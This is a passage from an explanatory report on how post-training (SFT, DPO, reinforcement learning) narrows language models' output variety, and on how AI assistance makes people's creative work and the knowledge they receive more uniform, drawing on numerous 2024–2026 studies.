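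GRPO normally divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny, possibly accidental differences between answers of similar quality. With this step, DARLING produced 3.35 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 without it. This difference was almost as large as the one made by the reward.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found a deeper problem with using GRPO to reward variety. An answer that differs from the rest of its group also makes the others count as more varied. Their higher rewards raise the group average, and GRPO subtracts that average from the answer's own score. With two equally good answers per prompt, both get a score of zero whether they are different or identical. For a bonus based on comparing pairs, the share of the intended effect that survives in a group of K answers is:

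(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is zero for two answers, a third for four and three-sevenths for eight, and always below a half. If the group has more than two answers, developers can compensate by enlarging a simple added bonus. But Gao and colleagues prove that no such adjustment fully corrects rewards that multiply quality by variety, as DARLING's does. Li and colleagues used groups of eight, so their results suggest that even a weakened bonus can help.

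Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, scores each answer by how much it changes the whole group's average reward. On NoveltyBench, ordinary GRPO with a reward for quality and variety collapsed in every run of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Team-GRPO kept the answers varied.

They also trained the model to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions, rather than to make its answers as varied as possible. With two answers per question, GRPO moved the model towards the majority's opinion, and its squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

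*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another approach, which trains one model to answer in several numbered modes and rewards differences between them only when quality is high enough. This can reduce collisions only if the service assigns different modes to different users, since the differences don't help if everyone gets mode 1.

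## At which stage of training the narrowing appears

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's answers more alike. Some blame preference tuning, where a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. Others blame the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Others think both stages mainly bring out preferences the base model already had. Developers would need a better reward in the first case, more varied example answers in the second, and a change to how they train the base model in the third.

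Early evidence linked the narrowing to preference tuning. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Some developers have since released intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure variety after each stage of training.

### Three training lines from one base model

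Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions. Each version answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers measured variety by wording, by the distance between embeddings, by whether answers contradicted one another, and by an effective number of dissimilar answers calculated from the embeddings.

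All the versions descend from one base model, which the Allen Institute trained further along three lines:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** had the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, measured by embeddings and averaged over the tasks.

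| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost more than half of the base model's variety during SFT and hardly any after that, while Instruct lost a good deal during both SFT and DPO. Both ended with about the same amount of variety. DPO may have removed less from Think because SFT had left less to remove.

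Instruct's SFT started from the Think version that had already been through SFT, not from the base model, so training on broader examples raised the remaining variety from 38% to 62%. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as well as the method, and they advise developers to draw example answers from many sources. But Think and Instruct also differ in their starting points and in the form of their examples. A cleaner test would train two versions that differ only in how many models wrote the examples.

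The researchers ruled out another explanation, that reasoning before each answer makes the answers alike. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell sharply on hard problems but variety hardly changed, though stories became slightly more varied.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the correct answers. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong programs. Some of the variety that RL-Zero kept also came from wrong answers. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

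Errors can't explain the loss of variety in stories. The effective number of dissimilar stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the tuned models, Think and Instruct. A judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A user who reads one story therefore probably benefits from the tuning, even though other users get similar stories.

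### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh ran each One-Word Census prompt 20 times on the intermediate versions of three models. The table gives the share of answers that match the most common answer among the census's 105 models. The last column shows how unpredictable each version's own answers were.

| Model | Stage | Share matching the common answer | Shannon entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
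| OLMo 3.1 32B | Base | 23% | 3.19 |
| | SFT | 54% | 1.35 |
| | DPO | 58% | 1.15 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 25% | 3.04 |
| | SFT | 37% | 1.87 |
| | DPO | 43% | 1.49 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 42% | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 5% | 3.92 |
| | SFT | 22% | 2.93 |
| | DPO | 19% | 2.88 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 18% | 3.00 |

SFT made the largest difference in all three. In the 32B model, it cut the effective number of answers, measured by entropy, from about 9 to 2.5, and the two later stages lowered it only to 2.1.

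But a base model may continue a prompt without answering it, so part of this step is learning to answer. Parikh also read the models' probabilities directly, for about six common answers in each category. Base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that percentage. In the 32B model it stayed at 68%, although the top answer's share of these answers' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%.

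That rise explains only part of the jump from 23% to 54% in the sampled answers. If the two tests are comparable, the base model gave one of the six common answers only about half the time (0.23/0.44), and the fine-tuned model did so about 93% of the time (0.54/0.58). The census figures don't show whether the rest of the base model's output was stray text, in which case users lost nothing, or less common trees and tools.

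### Training on a single metaphor

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT brings out and strengthens preferences already in the base model but does not create them. They tested this by controlling the SFT data.

Researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When asked for 100 metaphors on each test topic, the trained model favored one comparison for most of them, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The most common comparison for each topic made up 39% of answers on average, although no training example had linked it to that topic.

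In separate runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to the training examples:

- **The comparison the model already used most** rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- **The sixth most common comparison** reached only 1% to 12%.
- **A comparison to food**, such as "Time is a sandwich", did not take hold for any topic. The model usually kept its old favorite.

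So an example's effect depended heavily on what the model already tended to say. If the same holds for ordinary SFT, a few clichés among the examples could greatly increase collisions, while a few original metaphors would reduce them only slightly.

But the food metaphor did take hold when Fortier and colleagues repeated it. They tried this only for time, where five to seven copies were enough. SFT can therefore add a new preference, given enough examples. Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data. Their runs were also small, and the version they kept had gone through its data 14 times, so it had trained on a single added metaphor 14 times. Five to seven copies made up roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of the training set, and the same share of Think's 2.3 million examples would be more than 11,000.

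Fortier and colleagues also looked directly for the preferences in base models. They gave three models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", sometimes preceded by "Sure! Happy to help." With that preface, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Without the preface, the metaphors were more varied.

A base model's most common metaphor also depended on the examples in the prompt. After three well-known metaphors, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of cases, but after three less conventional ones, it did so in only 29%. The most common metaphor could also change in training. The Llama base model with the cheerful opening most often compared language to a bridge, but the fine-tuned version most often compared it to a map.

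These experiments show that a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant, but they don't show that it learned this from what people write. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the text the base models had trained on, and in a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in such text did not by itself predict which comparison the models would use most. Developers may also include assistant-style text in a base model's training, as the Olmo 3 team did. The words "Sure! Happy to help." could then trigger habits the model had picked up from other assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others because it may have seen more assistant-style text.

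### One base model, many distributions

A base model's answers vary so much with the prompt that its behavior is hard to characterize. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured this variation on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a random digit. They used 100 different phrases to introduce the answer, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to more formal ones, and collected 2,000 answers per phrase. One phrase might lead a base model to favor 7 and another to favor 1. After SFT, the model gave nearly the same distribution whatever the phrase.

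This affects collisions between users who word their requests differently. Suppose a base model outputs 7 in 60% of draws under one user's wording and 1 in 60% of draws under another's, with the other digits equally likely. Two draws under the same wording match about 38% of the time, but the two users' answers match only about 7% of the time. If SFT gives both wordings the first distribution, the users' answers match about 38% of the time, even though neither distribution is more concentrated than before.

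For every task except random color names and one-word metaphors about time, the distribution after SFT was close to one that the base model had already produced with some phrase. Samanta and colleagues therefore think SFT selects an existing distribution, which DPO and reinforcement learning then sharpen. But they picked the closest of 100 distributions after seeing the result, which makes a fairly close match less surprising.

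Ansari's study of random numbers is harder to reconcile with the idea that tuning only reveals preferences. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B chose 17 only about 3% of the time, slightly less often than a fair choice from 1 to 30 would. After tuning, it almost always chose 17. The base model's most likely number remained the most likely after tuning in only three of the 15 pairs. Tuned models also avoided round numbers. For choices from 1 to 100, multiples of 10 had 92% of their fair share in the median base model and almost none in the median tuned one. However, Ansari used a single prompt format for the base models, so another wording may favor 17, as Samanta and colleagues' theory would predict. The study also compares base models only with finished models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

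Parikh found a similar case in OLMo 3.1 32B. When asked to pick a word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common word, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but a fictional random-word tool in those examples returns it more often than any other word. The base model could still have had around a 1% chance of producing the word, so SFT may have amplified a rare answer instead of adding a new one. DPO then reduced the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

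### The case for blaming preference tuning

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the narrowing to DPO rather than SFT. Liu asked models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, collected ten answers to each, and used a program to group the answers by overlap in wording. The table shows results for the Zephyr model at successive stages of its training. The last column is the lowest collision probability consistent with the other figures.

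| Stage | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups | Minimum collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 1.6% |
| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 4.2% |
| DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 7.6% |

Liu's conclusion is based on the first column of figures, where the number of questions rose from three to eight during DPO. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages, 0.65 during SFT and 0.62 during DPO.

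The share of questions with only one group also tends to overstate the effect of the last training stage. If a model's most common answer has a 30% probability, ten answers will almost never all match it. At 70%, all ten match about 3% of the time, and at 90%, about 35%. Suppose SFT raises the answer's probability from 30% to 70% and DPO raises it to 90%. Liu's measure would then rise by 3 points during SFT and 32 during DPO, although SFT changed the probability more.

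The effect was much stronger in Qwen3 14B, where the share of questions with only one group of answers was 1% for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. The developers have not released the versions in between, so this doesn't show which stage was responsible. The answers were also limited to 40 tokens, which left less room for different wording. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens in a test with 50 of the questions, the tuned model's share dropped from 32% to 8%.

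### Why studies of the same model disagree

Three of the studies tested Tülu 3 8B, so differences between models can't be the main reason for their conflicting results.

| Study and task | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh: share of one-word answers matching the common answer | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Fortier and colleagues: similarity of answers to open-ended requests | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
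| Liu: groups among ten answers to factual questions | 9.02 | – | 9.31 |

(The last figure from Fortier and colleagues is for Tülu 3.1.)

The stages after SFT made Tülu's answers slightly more varied by Parikh's and Liu's measures, but clearly more alike by Fortier and colleagues' measure, which averages embedding similarity over 100 requests from the "Artificial Hivemind" study. Style may explain part of this difference between the measures. When asked for music for a rainy night, the SFT version listed three songs, while the DPO version added an introduction and described each song. If DPO teaches a common style, the embeddings can become more similar even when the songs differ.

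Fortier and colleagues use these scores to argue that answers were already very similar after SFT. But in the dispute over the Hivemind study, answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, so Tülu's score of 0.706 is weak evidence that it was repeating ideas after SFT. Across the four models Fortier and colleagues tested, the requests with the most similar answers after SFT were mostly the same ones after DPO, so DPO seems to have strengthened an existing pattern more than it created a new one.

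Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the distance between embeddings, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

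Base models also produce irrelevant text, which can make their answers seem more varied, so Peter and colleagues compared only the key terms in each answer. In their study of climate solutions, the base models in eight families were still the most varied. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy more often and alternative economic systems less often. On poverty and homelessness, the average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 for base models to 0.59 for large tuned ones. Irrelevant text therefore probably doesn't explain all of the lost variety. The study doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

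Peter and colleagues also report that renewable energy was "44.7 times more likely" to appear in a large tuned model's answers than in a smaller base model's. That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If the base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the large tuned model would mention it in about 92%, or 4.6 times as often.

### Image generators

Preference tuning can also narrow the output of image generators. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that drift towards one glossy, overexposed style because the reward model scores it highly. The paper's benchmark uses 3,200 prompts that ask for particular people, styles, layouts and lighting, so it tests whether a model can follow varied requests, not whether two users with the same prompt get similar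 images.

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring collisions, because it tracks how much images from the same prompt differ during preference tuning. It compares standard DPO with a new method, APO, that restricts some kinds of change to the model more than others. Standard DPO preserved less variety than APO, both in how the images looked and in what they showed, and the gap widened during training. This supports the view that preference tuning contributes to narrowing in image models, and suggests that the choice of method affects how much variety remains. But the comparison covers only preference tuning, so it doesn't show how much variety the models had already lost.

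## What happens to creative work when many people use the same model

People who use a repetitive model can still produce varied work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a toy name can reject the first suggestion, change the second or combine it with an idea of their own. If half of all users keep the model's answer and the rest each come up with a unique name, finished names will match only a quarter as often as the model's outputs do, because a match requires both users to have kept the answer.

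Choosing among suggestions can also make collisions more common. If a model picks evenly among ten names, two users who each draw one name get the same one 10% of the time. But suppose every user draws ten times, and everyone likes the same name best. That name appears on a user's list 65% of the time, so two users both choose it 42% of the time.

### How people change AI drafts

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tracked this step in two experiments, in which 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group worked with GPT-5 mini, which they had to consult at least once and could otherwise use freely. Most of them asked it for a complete draft at some point (91% for stories and 83% for pitches).

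Measured by embeddings, the first AI drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted. Many story drafts opened with "I woke up in". Editing and further requests removed much of this similarity, but in 19 of 28 comparisons the final AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone. For stories, the overlap in wording almost disappeared, so the remaining similarity was probably in plot and style.

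The more AI text people kept, the more their stories resembled one another. Stories by people who kept little of it were about as varied as stories written without AI. But Jo and Raghavan did not randomly assign how much people kept, so those who kept little may have had more distinctive ideas from the start. Story writers also had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the model, so most began with an idea of their own.

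*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment that varied who supplied the idea for a metaphor. One group wrote a metaphor and an explanation of it without help, a second received AI suggestions for both, and a third thought of the metaphor themselves and received AI suggestions only for the explanation. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the others on its topic, so higher numbers mean less variety.

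| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI suggests only the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became significantly more alike only when the model suggested them. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the third group's texts were also significantly more alike than unaided ones. The texts therefore became more alike in whichever part the model helped write.

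Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This difference nearly disappeared when the model supplied the ideas, although the change could be due to chance. Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with AI personas based on the writers' real backgrounds. In the main comparison, even the most varied set of personas was only about 75% as diverse as the people who wrote without AI.

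### The toy made from a brick and a fan

The nine toys called "Build-a-Breeze Castle" come from a study that was originally about the quality of ideas, not their variety. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to solve problems such as choosing a gift for a teenager, making a toy, finding new uses for unused items and designing a dining table. Participants used ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), used Google search, or worked without help.

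Two groups of judges rated ideas from ChatGPT users as more creative without knowing where the ideas came from, according to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*. One group came from the same population as the participants, and the other consisted of experts with more than five years of business experience. Lee and Chung described the ideas as "incrementally new rather than radically new".

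In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis and got the same results. The advantage for ChatGPT users ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. Judges rated the ideas about equally creative whether or not people had modified them, and in one experiment, the time people spent on their answers was not significantly related to their ratings. People's edits to ChatGPT's answers therefore made little difference to the ratings, which makes it more likely that answers the model repeats across users will end up in finished work.

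Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of Wharton then reanalyzed data from five experiments to see how similar the ideas were. In the toy experiment, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with other ideas, according to the Mack Institute. The ideas people produced without AI were all distinct.

The 94% is the share of ideas that overlap with at least one other, which can be much higher than the probability that two randomly chosen ideas match. In a group of 100, 94 overlapping ideas could form 47 separate pairs, and two randomly chosen ideas would then match about 1% of the time. If all 94 shared one concept, the figure would be 88%. The actual probability is probably closer to 88%, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that nearly all the suggestions clustered around the same concept.

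Exact name matches were much rarer. With nine identical names, at least 2.9% of pairs would match in a group of 50, or 0.7% in a group of 100. If no two human ideas matched, the collision ratio is undefined for both names and concepts, but even a small group with no matches would show that people's ideas were much more varied than a single shared concept.

Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, though comparisons from the same experiment were not independent. One experiment showed no clear drop in variety. The researchers suggest that its task was so constrained that people's ideas would have varied little even without ChatGPT.

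Axios reported that they also tested GPT-4 and found its ideas more varied than those of GPT-3.5, but still much less varied than people's. Lee and Chung do not appear to have published a reply. The two analyses are compatible, since one is about the quality of each idea and the other is about how much the ideas differ from one another.

Meincke recommends starting with people's own ideas and then consulting several models. The first suggestion fits the metaphor experiment. The second may help less than it seems to, because models from different companies often favor the same answers.

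### Stories that start from an AI idea

An earlier experiment limited the model's contribution to a short plot summary. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the United Kingdom write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no AI, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas.

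Six hundred people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers offered one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by writers without access, and 3.7% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. For writers offered up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained little or nothing.

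The stories in both AI groups were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the average score by 0.871 points. They report this as a 10.7% increase because 0.871 is 10.7% of 8.10, the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the group without AI. They also report an 8.9% increase for writers offered up to five ideas. These percentages do not mean that the stories were 10.7% or 8.9% more similar.

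The percentage therefore depends on the two most extreme stories in the group without AI, and one very odd story could have made it much smaller. On the full scale, the increase is less than one point. Neither figure measures how often two writers produced the same plot.

The evidence for an increase may also be somewhat weaker than it looks. Doshi and Hauser used an ordinary regression, but the scores are not independent, because each one compares a story with all the others in its group. Jo and Raghavan note that standard tests understate the uncertainty in such cases.

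In the original experiment, all requests for an idea on the same topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt, which asked it to sum up an adventure story in that setting in three sentences. A later study, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, instead used ten AI personas to generate 300 plots, and found that such varied ideas can preserve the variety of the stories people write from them. At least part of the loss of variety in the original experiment may therefore have come from how the researchers set up the model.

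### When only some people use the model

Most experiments compare a group in which nobody uses AI with one in which everybody can. In a real population, some people use a model and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for such a mixture. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who introduced min-p.) They define diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of two pieces of work, so for exact matches it equals 1 − C. In terms of collisions, their formula becomes:

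C = (1 − x)² × C_without + x² × C_with + 2x(1 − x) × C_mixed

Here x is the share of people who use the model. C_without is the chance that two people who work without the model produce the same thing, C_with is the chance for two people who use it, and C_mixed is the chance when only one of the two uses it.

Suppose two users match 20% of the time, and all other pairs match 1% of the time.

| Share of people using the model | Collision probability |
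|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 16.4% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

The last tenth of the population to adopt the model adds 19 times as many collisions as the first tenth. Early adopters can therefore benefit from the model while causing hardly any visible loss of variety.

The first users can increase variety if the model gives answers that people rarely think of. For example, if two non-users match 10% of the time, two users match 20% of the time, and a user never matches a non-user, then C, the chance that two randomly chosen people match, falls from 10% to 6.7% when a third of people adopt the model. It rises to 20% when everyone does.

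Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks under several ways of working, using a large Qwen model. For one task, participants had to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars. Another suggested that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three published answers from the model all involve a sheet or wave of dark matter.

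Variety generally fell as a larger share of people used the model, and it fell fastest when they copied the model's answer. It fell less when people edited an AI draft or had the model finish their own draft, but their work was still less varied than that of people working alone. Having the model finish a person's draft produced better work than editing an AI draft, but saved hardly any time. Working with the model in smaller steps and using a mixture of models or personas also helped preserve variety.

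The values for partial adoption come from the formula, which assumes that people who don't use the model are unaffected by those who do. In practice, people see and copy one another's work. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) included this influence in its experiment and found that AI can increase variety.

In one experiment, 844 volunteers suggested creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a bottle, a table or a pair of pants. Each volunteer first saw example ideas. In the control group, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants, and every new answer became an example for the next person. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) replaced a few or many of the human examples. After 20 answers, each chain of participants started again with new examples.

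In the control group, ideas became more alike as a chain went on, because people drew on what they had just read. This narrowing stopped when people saw many AI examples. The full set of ideas was also more varied than in the control group, whether or not the AI ideas were labeled, but average creativity stayed the same. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect.

This result is compatible with the toy experiment because the two studies had different comparison groups. The people who invented toys without AI worked independently, while the control group in the chains saw only one another's ideas. ChatGPT's suggestions may be less varied than the ideas of isolated people but still bring something new to a group whose members copy one another. The participants in the chains also only read the AI ideas and did not ask a model to do the task for them.

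### The average effect across studies

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI with people working alone. They found that, on average, AI made work more alike across users, an effect they describe as small. They also found that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, does not explain the effect.

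*Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same data, reports a pooled effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pooled effect can't be converted into a collision probability because the studies used different tasks and measures of similarity.

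The effect was largest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and smaller for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when they need a specific solution. This seems to conflict with the one toy-study experiment in which a tight task may have hidden the effect. Perhaps a moderate constraint encourages people to accept the model's suggestion, while a very tight one makes everyone's answers alike even without AI.

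Most laboratory studies give everyone the same assignment, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary life. De Rooij and Biskjaer separately examined studies of essays and artworks that people produced before and after AI tools became common, and found a small but significant loss of variety there too. However, there were only a few such studies, and before-and-after comparisons can't rule out the influence of other changes over the same years.

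In a few other studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and some of the similarity seemed to persist. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this evidence preliminary.

Much of the best-known evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. But the experiments with GPT-5 mini and the large Qwen model also found a loss of variety, so the effect has not disappeared with newer models. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the size of the effect with the strongest models is unknown.

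### When each user gains and the pool narrows

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Each writer gets a better-rated story by using AI, so each has a reason to use it, but the stories as a whole become more alike. Their experiment shows both effects, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off overall. Whether anyone is depends on what the stories or ideas are for.

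Suppose a company asks 100 employees for product ideas and will build only the best one. If the quality of unaided ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 independent ideas scores about 2.51 on average. Now suppose the employees all use the same model and produce only ten different ideas between them, with the same spread in quality but a higher average. The table uses the smallest and largest gains in creativity from the Lee and Chung experiments.

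| Source of ideas | Average idea | Best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different ideas without AI | 0 | 2.51 |
| 10 different ideas with AI, small gain | 0.32 | 1.86 |
| 10 different ideas with AI, large gain | 1.88 | 3.42 |

With the small gain, each employee can expect to submit a better idea, but the company ends up with a worse product. With the large gain, the company benefits too, because the higher average more than makes up for the lost variety. The two effects balance at a gain of about 0.97. At that point, the company would do best if some employees used the model and others worked alone. If half worked alone and the other half still produced ten different ideas with the model, the best idea would score about 2.7.

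In their story experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that AI raised the average quality of stories, but they found no evidence that it made stories better than what especially creative people could write alone.

In other cases, variety is valuable in itself. A reader who buys a collection of 20 stories may get nothing from a plot that has already appeared in it. Usefulness ratings rose 9% when writers could request up to five AI ideas. If AI makes each story 9% more valuable to this reader, a collection with one repeat is still worth more than 20 different stories written without AI (19 × 1.09 = 20.7), but a collection with two repeats is worth less (18 × 1.09 = 19.6).

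Writers would not bear this loss if a publisher paid for each story on its own merits. The loss also would not have shown up clearly in the experiment's ratings, because each rater saw only six stories, two on each topic, and scored them one at a time.

Writers have a reason to avoid repetition if they lose out when their work resembles other people's. Jo and Raghavan tested this incentive by offering half their participants a bonus that only the most original submissions would receive. The other half could earn a bonus for technical quality, with no limit on the number of winners. Among people who used AI for the camera pitch, those offered the originality bonus wrote more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The median share of AI wording in their pitches was 67%, compared with 87% for those offered the quality bonus. The differences for stories were mostly in the same direction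 but were not statistically significant.

The bonus restored only part of the lost variety, though a larger one might restore more. The more original texts also scored somewhat lower for technical quality. Because the bonus combined a reward for originality with competition for a limited number of prizes, the experiment can't separate their effects. Experience with AI did not seem to help, since people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

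Individual and collective interests don't always conflict, however. In the metaphor experiment, AI-suggested ideas generally raised writers' ratings while making the metaphors more alike. But when non-native speakers worked with the model in their own language and had it translate the result into English, both ratings and variety improved, according to Dong and Yakura, although the evidence for greater variety was only suggestive.

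## Effects on the range of knowledge and opinion

People also ask chatbots for facts and arguments. If a thousand people ask whether a claim is true and all get the same reply, the reply may be the same because it is right, or just because one model answered everyone. In the second case, the agreement is only weak evidence that the reply is right.

### Why a thousand users are not a thousand checks

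Suppose a model has learned the facts behind 80% of yes-or-no questions and a misconception about the other 20%. It answers correctly 95% of the time in the first group and 5% in the second. A single user gets the right answer 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05).

If an observer has no idea whether a claim is true and hears that one user asked the model and got "true", the observer should raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 77%. If 999 more people ask and about 950 of the thousand get "true", the probability rises only to 80%, because the extra answers show what the model usually replies but not whether that answer is one of its misconceptions.

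Three people with unrelated sources, each right 77% of the time, would provide better evidence. If all three said "true", the odds that they were right would be (0.77/0.23)³, or about 37 to 1, a 97% chance. The majority of a thousand independent checkers would almost never be wrong, but the majority of the model's users would be wrong on one question in five.

The same problem arises when a thousand newspapers print one agency's story. Asking a second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. People could also check more independently by looking for evidence themselves, but *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that they increasingly leave that work to a model and treat its answer as a primary source of truth, a habit it calls "AI-derivative epistemology".

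### Counting the claims in chatbots' answers

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims that models make. They put each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, into 200 templates based on real users' questions, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". They gave these prompts to 27 models, once on their own and once with passages from web pages added, and collected 1.7 million responses.

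A Llama model split the responses into about 70 million claims. A smaller model then compared each claim with those most similar to it and grouped two claims together if each implied the other. This rule is stricter than embedding similarity, which is 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation.

The researchers measured the variety of the groups with Hill–Shannon diversity:

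diversity = exp[−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)]

Here p₁ is the share of claims in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Like 1/C, the result is an effective number, but it gives rare claims much more weight, so it is a better measure of the range of information available.

Wright and colleagues applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic and found a wider range of claims than in any model's output. Search averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. (A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of its full range than the models' samples did of theirs.

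Most models were much further behind. The study's statistical model estimates an average of about 940 effective claims without web passages and 1,600 with them. Large models had a narrower range than small ones.

However, the range generally widened in newer models. This happened in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. When Wright and colleagues instead averaged embedding similarity, as the "Artificial Hivemind" study had done, most of this improvement disappeared. Some reports that models are not becoming more varied may therefore result from how variety was measured. The newest model Wright and colleagues tested dates from August 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

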